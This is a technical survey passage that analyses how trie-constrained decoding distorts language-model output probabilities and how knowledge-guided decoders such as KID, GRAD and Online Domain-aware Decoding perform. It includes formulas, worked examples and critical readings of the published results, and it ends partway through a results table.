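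The general formula is in *AdapTrack* (2025) and *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026). Let m_t be the total probability of the allowed tokens at step t. Masked sampling then writes a valid sequence s with this probability:

P_mask(s) = P(s) / (m_1 × m_2 × … × m_n)

The more probability the mask removes while a sequence is generated, the more it inflates that sequence's probability. It multiplies the probability of Burma Road by 100 and that of Myanmar by 1.11. Facts written as text can run to many tokens, and the distortion grows at every step where the mask removes the model's most likely token.

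Soft reweighting has a milder version of the same problem, because the decoder also rescales the probabilities at every step. If continuations outside the trie carry a penalty of 1 instead of an infinite one, Burma Road makes up 4% of the valid output, much closer to the correct 1.6%. But the model then writes something outside the trie about 60% of the time.

To remove the distortion, a decoder would have to look ahead. Nie, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic*, define the future validity Φ(v) of a token as the probability that the model, writing freely after that token, would complete a valid sequence. The correct next-token distribution is then:

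P*(v) = P(v) Φ(v) / Σ_u P(u) Φ(u)

This is the bonus rule with ln Φ(v) as the bonus. The bonus is ln 0.01, or −4.6, for "Burma" and ln 0.9, or −0.1, for "Myanmar". The difference of 4.5 easily outweighs the model's initial preference for "Burma". Ordinary masking gives every allowed token the same bonus, so it is exact only if they all have the same future validity.

Nie and colleagues measured the distortion in Qwen3-8B. The total variation between masked sampling and the correct distribution ranged from 0.17 to 0.68 for sets of 3 to 24 valid strings in JSON. It reached 0.996 for strings of balanced brackets, an extreme case because the model would have written a valid string unaided only about once in ten million attempts.

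The risk grows with the probability that the model gives to invalid sequences. Ye, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient and Asymptotically Unbiased Constrained Decoding for Large Language Models*, call this probability p and prove that the KL divergence between the two distributions can be at least of the order of ln(1/(1 − p)). The theorem only shows that the divergence reaches this size for some model and some set of valid outputs, although the paper calls the bias universal. If a model already writes facts the way the trie stores them, a mask removes little probability and so distorts little, which is a good reason to show the model the graph's format in the prompt or to train it on that format.

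### What beam search repairs

Beam search with two beams keeps both "Burma" and "Myanmar" after the first token. After the second, it compares the sequence probabilities, 0.006 and 0.36, and chooses Myanmar. The forced "Road" no longer matters because its low probability counts against the whole sequence.

This works only if the decoder scores each token with its original probability. If it rescales the probabilities after masking, "Road" gets a probability of 1, the scores are 0.6 and 0.4, and beam search chooses Burma Road. For this reason, Jhaveri and colleagues' LinkedIn system, which retrieves people and qualifications with up to 1,800 beams, still computes the softmax total over the whole vocabulary at each step, even though the trie allows only a small part of it. The total differs from beam to beam, so it affects which beams the search keeps.

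The beam also has to be wide enough. If three starts have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and their valid continuations have probabilities 0.01, 0.01 and 0.9, a beam of width two drops the third start before scoring its continuation. That start accounts for 96% of the valid probability.

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Auto-Regressive Decoding Constrains Generative Retrieval*, studied how this affects a search for several correct results. They considered an ideal model that knows exactly how relevant every document is and writes a document's code token by token. If only a few documents are relevant, beam search can almost always find a best one and still lose about half of the first tokens that lead to relevant documents. This happens because the probability of a first token sums over everything that can follow it, so many mediocre documents can outweigh a single good one.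 On a standard collection of web search questions, the most probable first token led to a relevant document 90.5% of the time, but the 50 most probable of the 256 first tokens included only 67.5% of the tokens that led to relevant documents. These figures come from a simulation that used relevance scores from another search model. For a graph, the result suggests that beam search suits questions with one answer better than questions with several, such as which countries use the euro.

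### Correcting the distortion by resampling

The simplest exact method is rejection sampling, which lets the model generate text freely and discards any output that is not in the trie. It would need fewer than three attempts on average in the Burma example, where 36.6% of outputs are valid, but about ten million in the bracket example.

Ye and colleagues combine rejection with masking. Their decoder writes a sequence under the mask and multiplies the shares of probability m_t that the mask left at each step. It accepts the sequence with probability equal to that product, and otherwise starts again. Masked sampling writes Burma Road 60% of the time and Myanmar 40%, but the decoder accepts Burma Road only 1% of the time and Myanmar 90%. Accepted sequences are therefore in the ratio 0.006 to 0.36, which is exactly correct. After a set number of rejections, the decoder instead draws a fresh batch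 and picks one sequence with probability proportional to its product, which only approximates the correct distribution.

They tested this on the task of naming the Wikipedia entity that a passage mentions, with about six million titles as the valid outputs and a model that De Cao and colleagues had trained for the task. These are the average F1 scores over six datasets:

| Decoding method | F1 |
|---|---|
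| No restriction | 75.1 |
| Masking with a trie | 77.6 |
| Masking with up to four resampling attempts | 78.9 |
| Masking with two beams | 80.7 |
| Two beams and resampling | 81.0 |

The distortion reduced accuracy somewhat here, but two beams recovered more of the loss than resampling did, and adding resampling to the two beams gained almost nothing. Resampling helped more with Llama 3.2 3B, a small general model that had only three examples of the format in its prompt. On 400 searches for entities in DBpedia, its relevance score was 34.0 without restrictions, 60.0 with a trie and 73.5 with resampling. That fits the theory, since a model without special training puts more probability on titles that do not exist. The scores are noisy, however, since resampling with a limit of one attempt scored 64.0 when it should do no better than plain masking.

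Another approach, used by Dang and colleagues, is sequential Monte Carlo, which develops several unfinished texts in parallel and resamples them during writing. After each token, it weights each text by how much probability the mask left it, then draws the next set of texts at random according to those weights. Copies of better texts tend to replace those that the mask has forced into improbable continuations. On 500 questions that Llama 3.1 8B had to translate into database queries, plain masking was right 59.8% of the time with one text and 67.2% with eight. Adding the small statistical model that looks ahead raised accuracy with eight texts to 69.1%, but lowered it to 56.2% with one text, where there is nothing to resample.

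A decoder can also avoid the extra samples by predicting whether the text will end up valid. In *The Parser Already Knows*, Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to make this prediction, using 1,000 unconstrained outputs for each grammar (a set of rules for valid code). The decoder adds the logarithm of the prediction to each allowed token's logit. This made the KL divergence from the correct distribution four to five times smaller than with plain masking, and took at most 25% longer. The method may not transfer easily to a trie of facts, because the small model relies on the grammar's limited number of states, and a trie of facts has a separate state for almost every prefix.

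For small tries, the distortion can be removed completely. Nie and colleagues did this for sets of up to 2,000 strings by computing the future validity of every token. The method requires the model's probability for each stored sequence, which is practical for the paths around one entity but not for the 800 million facts in ReFactX. An estimate that looks only one token ahead needs less computation. It reduced the distortion for brackets by 14% but increased it for some of the JSON sets.

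### When the improbable fact is the right one

All of these corrections bring the output closer to the model's own preferences among valid sequences. This helps in the Burma example, because the low probability of "Road" is a sign that the trie has led the model to the wrong entity. But a continuation can also be improbable because the model has the fact wrong.

A different invented model, with the same numbers, has to write a fact from the trie before it answers the question about Australia's capital. It starts with the relation "capital" with probability 0.6 and "largest city" with probability 0.4. After "capital" it gives Canberra only 0.01 and Sydney nearly all the rest. After "largest city" it gives Sydney 0.9. Conditioning on valid sequences gives the fact about the largest city a probability of 98.4%, and the model will probably then answer "Sydney". Beam search with two beams also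 selects this fact. Plain masked sampling writes that the capital is Canberra 60% of the time, and greedy decoding with a mask does so every time.

The distortion sometimes improves factual accuracy, but the probabilities alone cannot show when. It helps to look at where in the triple the low probability falls. A low probability for the subject or relation usually means that the model would otherwise have written about something else, while a low probability for the object may mean that the graph is correcting the model. A decoder could therefore count the probabilities of the subject and relation when it ranks or resamples sequences, and ignore that of the object. With the numbers used here, this rule would choose both Myanmar and Canberra.

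## Knowledge Infused Decoding: shifting probability towards retrieved concepts

*Knowledge Infused Decoding* (KID) looks up its trie of extracted facts before every token and shifts the model's next-token distribution slightly towards the tokens it finds. It samples from the shifted distribution, so every token stays possible. The researchers tested it in 2022, mostly on GPT-2 and BART, which were small and already a few years old. KID raised nearly every score they reported, but most of those scores measure word overlap with a reference text, which is weak evidence of accuracy.

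### One update per token

The lookup, which follows links in the trie for up to four hops, gives KID a list of single tokens. KID then computes a reward by adding the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gives those tokens:

r = Σ_i Σ_{v in V_i} ln P(v)

P is the model's next-token distribution, and V_i is the set of tokens retrieved at hop i, so a token retrieved at two hops counts twice. If the lookup in the running example returns Canberra and Sydney, r is ln 0.30 + ln 0.50, or −1.90. The reward is never positive, and it rises towards zero as the retrieved tokens become more probable.

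KID then creates a second distribution Q, which starts as a copy of P, and changes it to increase this objective:

J(Q) = E[(Q(a)/P(a)) × r] − β KL(P‖Q)

E is an average over tokens a drawn from P. The ratio Q(a)/P(a) reweights that average as if the tokens came from Q. The second term penalizes moving away from the model's own distribution, and β sets the size of the penalty. KID changes Q in three small gradient steps, draws the next token from Q, and starts again from the model's distribution at the next position.

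KID also adjusts β as it generates text, with a target KL divergence of 0.02 nats (units based on natural logarithms). If the divergence at one token is 0.04 or more, KID doubles β for the next token. If it is 0.01 or less, KID halves β. Otherwise, β stays the same.

The objective comes from reinforcement learning, which normally changes a model's weights over many attempts to earn a higher reward. KID leaves the weights unchanged and discards each adjustment after one token. Its first author had earlier used reinforcement learning to guide a model that wrote extra training data, in *Data Boost* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2020).

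### A problem in the printed formula

Taken literally, the objective leaves the distribution unchanged. The reward r depends on P and the retrieved tokens, but not on Q or on the sampled token a. It is therefore the same number for every a and comes out of the average. The rest of the average is always 1:

Σ_a P(a) × Q(a)/P(a) = Σ_a Q(a) = 1

The first term equals r whatever Q is. Only the penalty depends on Q, and it is smallest when Q equals P.

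The program must do something else, because the choice of passages strongly affects the text it writes. The obvious repair is to compute the reward from Q, so that making a retrieved token more probable increases the reward. With that change, the objective has an exact solution. If n(v) is the number of hops that return token v, and N is the sum of these counts, the best Q is:

Q(v) = (β P(v) + n(v)) / (β + N)

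This is the mixing rule, with weight α = N/(β + N) on a distribution that gives each retrieved token v probability n(v)/N. Li and Song's trade-off led to the bonus rule instead because they measured the evidence differently and took the divergence in the other direction. Three gradient steps move towards the mixing solution but may stop well short of it.

On this reading, the reward weights every retrieved token equally, whether or not it fits the sentence. Rewarding the logarithm of the retrieved tokens' combined probability would instead multiply all their probabilities by the same factor, preserving the model's relative preferences among them. Adding separate logarithms gives the largest proportional increases to the tokens that the model considers least likely.

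The paper is also unclear about what the three steps change. It defines Q as a vector that starts as a copy of P, but explains the effect as a shift in the model's hidden states, the internal numbers from which the network computes its logits. Changing the hidden states would probably raise the probability of other tokens that the network represents similarly, so making Canberra more likely could also make Sydney more likely.

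### How small the nudge is

The best case for KID in the running example is a lookup that returns only Canberra. If the other tokens shrink in proportion to make room, raising Canberra from 0.30 to 0.40 gives a divergence of

0.30 ln(0.30/0.40) + 0.70 ln(0.70/0.60) = 0.022

which is already above the target. Canberra overtakes Sydney at a probability of 0.417, where the divergence is 0.029. Even the cheapest way to draw level, which takes probability only from Sydney and leaves both cities at 0.40, costs 0.025.

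The table shows the resulting probabilities at the target and at the two points where KID changes β. The last column is for a retrieved token to which the model assigns a very low probability.

| Divergence | Canberra (from 0.30) | Sydney (from 0.50) | Token that starts at 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 (β halves) | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.031 |
| 0.02 (target) | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.044 |
| 0.04 (β doubles) | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.067 |

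At the target divergence, greedy decoding would still write "Sydney", but KID samples, so the chance of "Canberra" rises from 30% to about 40%. The divergence can also exceed the target. KID allows any value between 0.01 and 0.04, and when a token goes past 0.04, KID still samples from that token's distribution and raises the penalty only for the next token. Some shifts will therefore be large enough to make "Canberra" more likely than "Sydney".

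The trie lookup would return both cities here, so the mixing solution at the target gives Canberra a probability of 0.37 and leaves Sydney at 0.50.

A token that starts with a probability of 0.01 becomes about four times as likely at the target, but the model still writes something else more than 95% of the time. KID therefore does little for facts that a model has stored but almost never expresses.

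Pinsker's inequality limits the change in the probability of any event to √(KL/2), which is 0.10 at the target. Sampling from Q instead of P would then need to change at most about one token in ten. Reference answers on ELI5 average around 220 tokens, so up to 22 of them could differ. Each changed token also affects the distributions that follow, so a weak push at every token can still change a long answer considerably.

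The small target also limits the damage from irrelevant facts. When none of the retrieved tokens fits the position, the model gives them almost no probability, and mixing at the target raises their combined probability to about 2%. The sampler's cut-off for improbable tokens would probably remove most of that.

### Scores on six tasks

The main experiments used GPT-2 medium, with 345 million parameters (weights), and BART-large, with 406 million. The researchers fine-tuned both models, training them further on examples of each task, and then compared KID with ordinary beam search and sampling. Two of the six tasks were question answering, on ELI5 and on MS MARCO, a set of search questions with written answers. Two were story writing, where the model had to write an ending to a four-sentence story or, in αNLG, an event that would explain two observations. The other two used sets of conversations,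 Wizard of Wikipedia and MuTual.

These are the ROUGE-L scores, out of 100. "Ordinary" is the better of beam search and sampling.

| Task | GPT-2, ordinary | GPT-2, KID | BART, ordinary | BART, KID | Best published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELI5 | 25.4 | 26.6 | 25.1 | 26.3 | 26.2 |
| MS MARCO | 51.2 | 53.9 | 53.5 | 56.9 | 57.2 |
| Story endings | 20.6 | 21.2 | 20.9 | 21.3 | 20.8 |
| αNLG | 25.7 | 26.9 | 34.1 | 35.6 | 45.0 |
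| Wizard of Wikipedia | 12.1 | 15.9 | 15.0 | 16.6 | 15.5 |
| MuTual | 20.3 | 22.4 | 20.6 | 22.7 | – |

KID scored higher than ordinary decoding in every comparison, by 0.4 to 3.8 points, with two quite different models. However, two of the six tasks involve invented stories, where a higher score has little to do with factual accuracy.

RAG (retrieval-augmented generation), a system that gives BART the retrieved passages as part of its input, had the best published score on MS MARCO and was also the source of the 26.2 on ELI5. But where the paper compares KID with other ways of adding knowledge, it reports only 21.4 for RAG on ELI5. KID with GPT-2 leads RAG by 5.2 points if RAG's score is 21.4, but by only 0.4 if it is 26.2. The paper doesn't explain the difference, and the abstract's broad claim that KID outperforms other systems looks much stronger against the lower score.

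The same comparison covers two more question sets, PIQA (everyday physical tasks) and PubMedQA (medicine). With all the training data, KID scored highest on ELI5 but slightly below the best system on the other three. RAG scored highest on MS MARCO, and QA-GNN, a system that runs a neural network over a knowledge graph, scored highest on PIQA (19.1 against 18.4) and PubMedQA (11.7 against 11.5).

With only 10% of the training data, KID led on all four. The paper presents this as a sign that KID transfers well to new subjects. But GPT-2 with KID scored 15.2 on ELI5 after training on a tenth of the data and 20.2 with no task training. RAG scored 5.7 after the same limited training, while plain BART scored 20.6 with no task training. Training on the small sample seems to have made the models worse, so KID's lead there may only mean that its score fell less.

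KID helped less when the model was already good at the task. On ELI5, it added 4.1 points to GPT-2 medium without fine-tuning and 1.2 points with it. The researchers also tested two larger models that they call GPT-3. These are actually GPT-Neo, a public imitation with 1.3 or 2.7 billion parameters, while the original GPT-3 has 175 billion. Without fine-tuning, KID added 2.5 points to the smaller GPT-Neo and 2.1 to the larger. With fine-tuning, it added 1.1 points to the smaller one. Three model sizes are too few to establish a firm trend, but the results give no reason to expect a large gain on a much stronger model.

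The scores with KID were also close. GPT-2 medium and the smaller GPT-Neo, both fine-tuned, reached 26.6, and the larger GPT-Neo reached 26.7 without fine-tuning. ROUGE-L scores on ELI5 may have little room to rise above that level.

### Wrong passages do more harm than right ones do good

The most informative experiment changed only the retriever. The researchers replaced the default with a random retriever and with two standard alternatives, TF-IDF and the retriever from BLINK, an entity-linking system. TF-IDF ranks passages by the words they share with the question and gives rare words more weight. The table also includes scores for fine-tuned BART with ordinary sampling and no trie.

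| Passages from | ELI5: top passage from reference source | ELI5: ROUGE-L | Wizard of Wikipedia: top passage from reference source | Wizard of Wikipedia: ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trie | – | 25.1 | – | 15.0 |
| Random retriever | 3.4% | 16.5 | 15.6% | 9.5 |
| BLINK | 8.9% | 21.5 | 24.3% | 10.0 |
| TF-IDF | 11.0% | 20.9 | 41.9% | 15.4 |
| Default retriever | 17.3% | 26.3 | 45.5% | 16.6 |

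On ELI5, the trie raised the score by 1.2 points with the default retriever, but lowered it by 8.6 with random passages and by about four with the two standard alternative retrievers. On Wizard of Wikipedia, TF-IDF found the reference source almost as often as the default retriever and gave a small gain, while BLINK and the random retriever lowered the score. KID therefore needs a good retriever just to match decoding without the trie. Part of the loss with other retrievers may come from settings that the researchers had tuned for the default one.

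A loss of 8.6 points is surprising for a method that aims to move each token's distribution by only 0.02 nats. Either many small shifts add up over a long answer, or the actual divergence often exceeds the target.

On Wizard of Wikipedia, 15.6% of the random retriever's passages came from the reference source, but a passage drawn at random from all 21 million would almost never do so. The retriever must have drawn from a much smaller pool, so truly irrelevant passages might do even more harm.

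RAG, by contrast, scored 21.4 on ELI5 with its own retriever and 21.3 with random passages, which suggests that it mostly made little use of what it retrieved. The researchers also counted how many words from the reference source's triples appeared in each answer. On this measure, KID scored 4.4 with good passages and 1.3 with random ones, while RAG scored about 2.6 with either. KID therefore uses the passages more than RAG does, which can help or hurt accuracy depending on the passages.

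Performance also depends on which facts the lookup returns at each step. Little KID, a simplified version, keeps the extracted words in a plain list and pushes towards all of them at every token. It scored 14.3 on ELI5, against 26.6 for the full method with GPT-2. The number of hops followed in the trie seems to matter much less. The full method uses four, and varying this from one to eight changed the ELI5 score by no more than about 0.3 points.

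### What ELI5 scores can measure

ELI5 was a doubtful test even before KID. *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering* (2021) reported that its own retrieval-based system got about the same ROUGE-L with random passages as with relevant ones. People who compared the two sets of answers side by side confirmed the finding. One cause was that at least 81% of the validation questions had a paraphrase in the training set, so a model could do well by repeating an answer from training.

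The same study found that longer outputs score higher and that model outputs outscore human-written answers. The best existing answer to a similar training question scores 27.4, higher than every ELI5 score for KID, although the two studies may not have scored exactly the same questions. A gain from 25.4 to 26.6 on this scale is hard to interpret as a gain in factual accuracy.

The overlap probably helps KID in a second way, because the published code builds the trie from searches on the training questions. If most test questions closely resemble a training question, the trie will usually hold facts on the right subject. For a question unlike any in the training set, the experiments with poor retrievers suggest that KID could do worse than ordinary decoding.

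One sample answer shows the kind of error that word overlap misses. Asked whether marijuana impairs driving, the fine-tuned model with KID answers that cannabis users are more likely to cause a vehicle collision, which agrees with a retrieved passage. It adds that such a driver "may still think that they can drive safely", but another retrieved passage reports nearly the opposite, that people under the influence of cannabis "appear to perceive that they are indeed impaired". The part of the trie shown in the paper contains phrases such as "vehicle collision" and "subjects under cannabis", but not that finding. KID can make relevant words more likely without ensuring that the model combines them into a correct claim.

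The demonstration in the published code for *Knowledge Infused Decoding* runs the same question through GPT-2 without fine-tuning. Ordinary sampling produces a garbled sentence about university researchers and never answers. With KID, the model correctly answers yes but then adds that marijuana makes some people with a medical condition unable to drive for an extended period, which no source supports. A test that checked only the yes or no would count this as a success for KID.

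### What the human raters judged

The only direct evidence on factuality comes from ratings by 300 participants recruited on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Each participant rated five texts from 1 to 7 for relevance, factuality and fluency without knowing where the texts came from. Reflective decoding, an earlier method, combines a model that reads forwards with one that reads backwards. These are the average factuality ratings.

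| Source of text | ELI5 | αNLG | Wizard of Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 4.95 | 5.35 | 4.72 |
| KID | 4.87 | 5.30 | 4.53 |
| Sampling | 4.61 | 5.19 | 4.38 |
| Beam search | 4.37 | 5.17 | 4.20 |
| Reflective decoding | 4.23 | 5.25 | 4.41 |

KID has the highest rating of any decoding method on all three tasks, leading sampling by 0.26 points on ELI5 and by less on the other two. The researchers tested each method only against the human texts, and found no significant difference for KID on any task. That doesn't show that KID is as factual as a person, since a small study can miss a real difference. It also doesn't show that KID beats sampling, because they never tested one against the other.

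A rough calculation suggests that they would have struggled to show it. Three hundred people rated five texts each, which makes 1,500 texts, or 100 for each average if they were spread evenly over three tasks and five sources. If ratings had a standard deviation of 1.4, which is plausible on a seven-point scale, the difference between two averages would have a standard error of about 0.20. A lead of 0.26 could then easily be chance, although matching the texts by question would make the comparison somewhat more precise.

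The ELI5 significance figures also probably contain an error. Beam search has a lower factuality rating than sampling, but in the paper's table sampling is significantly worse than the human answers (p < 0.01) and beam search is not (p = 0.14). In the paper's text, beam search and reflective decoding are the significantly worse methods. If the two p-values were swapped, then sampling, like KID, was not significantly less factual than the human answers.

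Raters answered the question "What's the factuality level of the generated text?", which didn't require them to look anything up, so their ratings probably measure how plausible a text sounds. ELI5 questions often concern specialised subjects, and even the human answers averaged only 4.95. The question's meaning is unclear on αNLG, where the text is an invented event in a story. Atomic-fact precision would suit ELI5 much better, but Min and colleagues introduced it a year later.

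KID's fluency ratings were 0.04 to 0.07 points below those for sampling on all three tasks, which is too little to matter. The researchers also asked raters how natural a set of ELI5 answers sounded, collecting at least 15 ratings for each answer. The answers were between 80 and 260 tokens long. Ratings for beam search and sampling fell as the answers got longer, while KID's stayed steadier. The researchers suggest that a model's mistakes accumulate as it builds on its own output, and that the trie keeps pulling it back to the subject. That is plausible, and staying on the subject has some value, but a long answer can do so and sound natural while still being false.

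### Later use

Nobody appears to have published a replication of KID or a test of it on newer models. The researchers suggested trying it on the full-size GPT-3. *KCTS* (2023), which introduced a later method for steering text towards supplied knowledge, compares its method with three other forms of guided decoding but not with KID. KID also seems to have had few users outside research. Microsoft, which employed most of the researchers, has a public demonstration on the hosting site Replicate that lists 278 runs. A run there usually finishes within 11 minutes on an Nvidia T4, a modest data-centre chip.

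## Adding scores from a token graph or trie to the model's output

*Knowledge Infused Decoding* has to extract triples from text before it can change any probabilities. Two newer methods skip the extraction and store only which tokens have followed which in a set of texts. GRAD adds the stored scores to the model's logits, and Online Domain-aware Decoding averages stored probabilities with the model's own. Neither store has named relations, so a high score means that a continuation has occurred before, not that it is true. Both methods also have to set how much weight the stored values get. Other recent work sets the weight by measuring, at each token, how confident the model is and how much its predictions conflict with the supplied facts.

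### GRAD's graph of token pairs

*GRAD* (Nguyen, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) builds a graph in which each node is a token and each arrow leads to a token that has followed it. To build the graph, the method runs the model once over 100 examples from a benchmark, each a question with its correct answer. An arrow's weight is the sum of the logits the model computes for the second token each time it follows the first. If "Paris" follows "is" three times, with logits of 12, 15 and 13, the arrow from "is" to "Paris" has a weight of 40.

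During generation, the decoder looks up the last token, rescales the weights of the arrows that leave it, and adds them to the model's logits:

z′(v) = z(v) + α g(v)

Here g(v) is the rescaled weight, which is zero if no arrow leads to v, and α sets the strength of the bonus. Under this bonus rule, GRAD picks the token with the highest total.

The lookup uses only the last token, so it returns the same scores after "The capital of Australia is" as after "The capital of France is". If "Paris" follows "is" in the examples, it gets a boost in both sentences. "Canberra" gets a boost only if it also follows "is" somewhere in the examples.

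The graph is also small. For PreciseWikiQA, a set of short factual questions about Wikipedia articles, the graph built from 100 examples has 1,708 tokens and 3,764 arrows. It could contain the answers to the 1,000 test questions only by coincidence, so any improvement probably comes from changes in wording, format or how often the model attempts an answer.

Summing logits also makes the arrow weights somewhat arbitrary. Adding a constant to every logit leaves the model's probabilities unchanged but changes the arrow weights, especially for the pairs that occur most often.

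An earlier method from the same group, *Retrieval-augmented Decoding for Improving Truthfulness in Open-ended Generation* (2025), used more of the context than GRAD does. It turned each short window of tokens into a vector, stored it with the model's logits for the next token, and retrieved the logits whose windows best matched the current text. Nguyen and colleagues object that this loses the order of the tokens, but GRAD itself preserves order only from one token to the next.

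### A rescaling formula that enlarges the scores

A sum of many logits can be far larger than any logit the model produces at a single step, so GRAD rescales the arrow weights. The stated purpose is to match the size of the model's logits. The printed formula is:

g(v) = w(v) × (max w / max z)

Here w(v) is the weight of the arrow to v, max w is the largest weight leaving the current token, and max z is the model's largest logit. If max w is 40 and max z is 20, the printed formula gives a largest score of 40 × 40/20 = 80, but it should be 20 to match the model. Inverting the fraction gives 40 × 20/40 = 20, which is surely what the researchers intended. The printed formula is also wrong when max w is smaller than max z. If max w is 10, the largest score becomes 5 instead of 20.

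At α = 1, a bonus of 80 would decide the next token almost regardless of the model's logits. Even with the corrected bonus of 20, the graph's top-scoring token would overtake every token without an arrow unless its original logit was negative. At α = 0.1, the corrected bonus is 2, which multiplies a token's odds by about seven.

Nguyen and colleagues used α = 1 on two benchmarks and 0.1 on the third, WikiQA, where the model answers questions without a passage. Their main WikiQA score is the share of truthful answers multiplied by the share of informative ones. For Qwen2.5 3B it was 57.4 without the graph, 59.6 at α = 0.1, 41.9 at α = 1 and 11.9 at α = 2. The steep fall at higher α is consistent with a bonus that overrides the model, but it doesn't show which version of the formula the program used.

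### What GRAD changed

The experiments used three small models, Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion and 3 billion parameters and Llama 3.2 with 3 billion. On PreciseWikiQA, another language model classified each response as correct, wrong or a refusal. The table gives percentages of all questions, with "wrong" calculated as the remainder. KAPING is an existing method that puts triples in the prompt.

| Model | Method | Correct | Refused | Wrong |
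|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | Greedy | 25.5 | 15.5 | 59.0 |
| | GRAD | 26.2 | 25.7 | 48.1 |
| | KAPING | 27.0 | 11.6 | 61.4 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | Greedy | 19.2 | 35.3 | 45.5 |
| | GRAD | 20.2 | 38.3 | 41.5 |
| | KAPING | 16.1 | 56.2 | 27.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Greedy | 20.5 | 2.1 | 77.4 |
| | GRAD | 27.4 | 7.1 | 65.5 |
| | KAPING | 21.2 | 6.6 | 72.2 |

GRAD raised correct answers by 0.7 and 1.0 points for the two Qwen models and by 6.9 points for Llama. It raised refusals by 10.2, 3.0 and 5.0 points, respectively, so for the Qwen models most of the wrong answers it removed became refusals. With 1,000 questions, the difference between two such percentages would have a standard error of nearly two points if the samples were independent, and somewhat less here because both methods answered the same questions. Of the gains in correct answers, only Llama's is clearly more than chance.

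The smallest gain, GRAD's on the 1.5B model, may not be real. The share of correct answers can be calculated from the paper's refusal rate and its hallucination rate, which is the share of attempted answers that were wrong. For greedy decoding, this calculation matches the reported share. For GRAD on the 1.5B model, it gives 23.9% instead of the reported 26.2%, which would be a drop from greedy decoding. KAPING's figures for the Qwen models are also inconsistent.

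The gain on Qwen2.5 3B depends on the settings. With α at 0.1 or 0.5, or with a graph built from 10 or 50 examples, GRAD scored between 18.6% and 19.0%, slightly below greedy decoding. The 20.2% in the main results equals the score at the best setting, so the researchers seem to have chosen the settings using the test questions.

GRAD's gains were more consistent on FaithEval, which tests whether a model sticks to a supplied passage. In one subset, the passages lack the answer and the right response is "unknown". GRAD raised accuracy there by 9.7, 6.2 and 6.5 points when the scoring also accepted equivalent wordings. In the other subset, the passages contradict each other and the right response is "conflict". The gains there were at most about two points. GRAD built each graph from 100 examples of the subset being tested. If those examples all end in the same answer, the graph will favour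 that answer whatever the passage contains.

A method can also score well on FaithEval without giving the true answer. One question asks where the 1973 Norrmalmstorg bank robbery took place and comes with two passages, one of which was altered for the test to say Tokyo instead of Stockholm. GRAD's answer, "conflict", counted as correct, while two other methods got no credit for the true answer, "Stockholm".

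On WikiQA, the combined score rose by between 1.0 and 2.2 points. In the paper's main example, greedy decoding says the last La Niña ran "from October 2020" and GRAD writes "from July 2020". Nguyen and colleagues explain that the graph had no entry for this context and only made a space more likely after "from", which led to a different month. Nothing in the graph concerned La Niña. WikiQA was released in 2015, so its reference answers cannot support any date in 2020, and the language model that marked GRAD's answer correct must have relied on something else.

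### KAPING and the contrastive methods

KAPING retrieves the ten triples most relevant to a question and puts them in the prompt. On WikiQA, it lowered the combined score by 12.7 points for Qwen2.5 1.5B, 31.8 for Qwen2.5 3B and 46.9 for Llama. But Nguyen and colleagues built KAPING's knowledge graph from the same 100 examples as GRAD's, so it had almost no facts about the test questions. When asked who Queen Elizabeth II's mother was, a model with KAPING replied that the information provided contained no facts about her. The comparison suggests that irrelevant triples in the prompt can do more damage than a weak bonus for irrelevant tokens. It does not show which method works better when the facts are relevant.

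The other baselines are contrastive methods, which compare two sets of logits and enlarge the difference. Context-aware decoding (CAD) compares the model with and without the supplied context, DoLa compares a late layer of the model with an earlier one, and Instructive Decoding compares the normal prompt with a misleading one. Across three models, two FaithEval subsets and two ways of scoring, these methods got exactly the same score as greedy decoding in 35 of 36 comparisons. Some answers changed, but not always to the correct one. In the robbery question, CAD changed "Tokyo" to "Stockholm", but only "conflict" counted as correct.

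On PreciseWikiQA, the contrastive methods lowered the share of correct answers in eight of nine comparisons. WikiQA was a poor test of CAD because it had no passage to remove. The prompts suggest that the comparison removed only the instruction to answer in one or two sentences.

### Online Domain-aware Decoding

A trie can use more of the context than GRAD's graph does. Abu-Shaira and Shi (2026), in *Online Domain-aware LLM Decoding for Continual Domain Evolution*, consider a company whose product names keep changing after it has trained its customer-service model. Their method, ODD, updates a trie as new text arrives, storing every token sequence up to a set length. Before generating each token, it searches the trie for every ending of the text so far, from the last token alone to longer phrases.

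Each candidate's score gives equal weight to how often it has occurred, how long the matching phrase is, and how recently it appeared. The highest score becomes that candidate's probability, and the other candidates share the remaining probability. The decoder also adjusts the temperature of the model's distribution until its highest probability equals the trie's.

ODD then applies the mixing rule with a weight that changes at every token. The model's share is γ and the trie's is 1 − γ:

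γ = m / (m + k)

m = (1 − H/ln|V|) × (1 − D)

k = s + (1 − s) × s² × (1 − exp(−r/3))

The model's confidence, m, depends on H, the entropy of its distribution. H is zero if one token has all the probability and ln|V| if all |V| tokens in the vocabulary are equally likely. D is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the top candidates of the model and the trie, which is zero when they match and at most ln 2. The trie's confidence, k, starts from s, the trie's highest probability, and grows with r, the number of consecutive steps at which the model and the trie have ranked the same token first.

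Suppose a company has replaced its 4G plan with a 5G plan. In this example, which uses invented numbers, the model gives "4G" 0.9 and "5G" 0.1, while the trie gives "4G" 0.2 and "5G" 0.8. The temperature step flattens the model's distribution to 0.8 and 0.2. With GPT-2's 50,257-token vocabulary, the entropy term is 0.97 and D is 0.19, so m is 0.78. With no recent agreement, k is 0.80, which makes γ 0.495. The mixture gives "5G" 0.503, slightly more than the 0.497 it gives "4G".

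The method lowers the model's weight when the model and trie disagree and raises the trie's weight when they agree, but it never lowers the trie's weight when the trie's text is wrong. This is reasonable for official company notices but risky for unchecked text.

Abu-Shaira and Shi tested ODD with GPT-2 medium on about 26,000 telecom customer-service exchanges. They trained the model on 60% of the exchanges and kept 30% for testing. They filled in placeholders for things like plan names with values that changed over time, either abruptly, incrementally or gradually. They compared ODD with greedy decoding and with a version that adjusts only the temperature. Of these two baselines, the table shows greedy decoding, which did better on ROUGE-L (scored out of 100 here).

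| Change in names | ROUGE-L, greedy | ROUGE-L, ODD | Exact match, greedy | Exact match, ODD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
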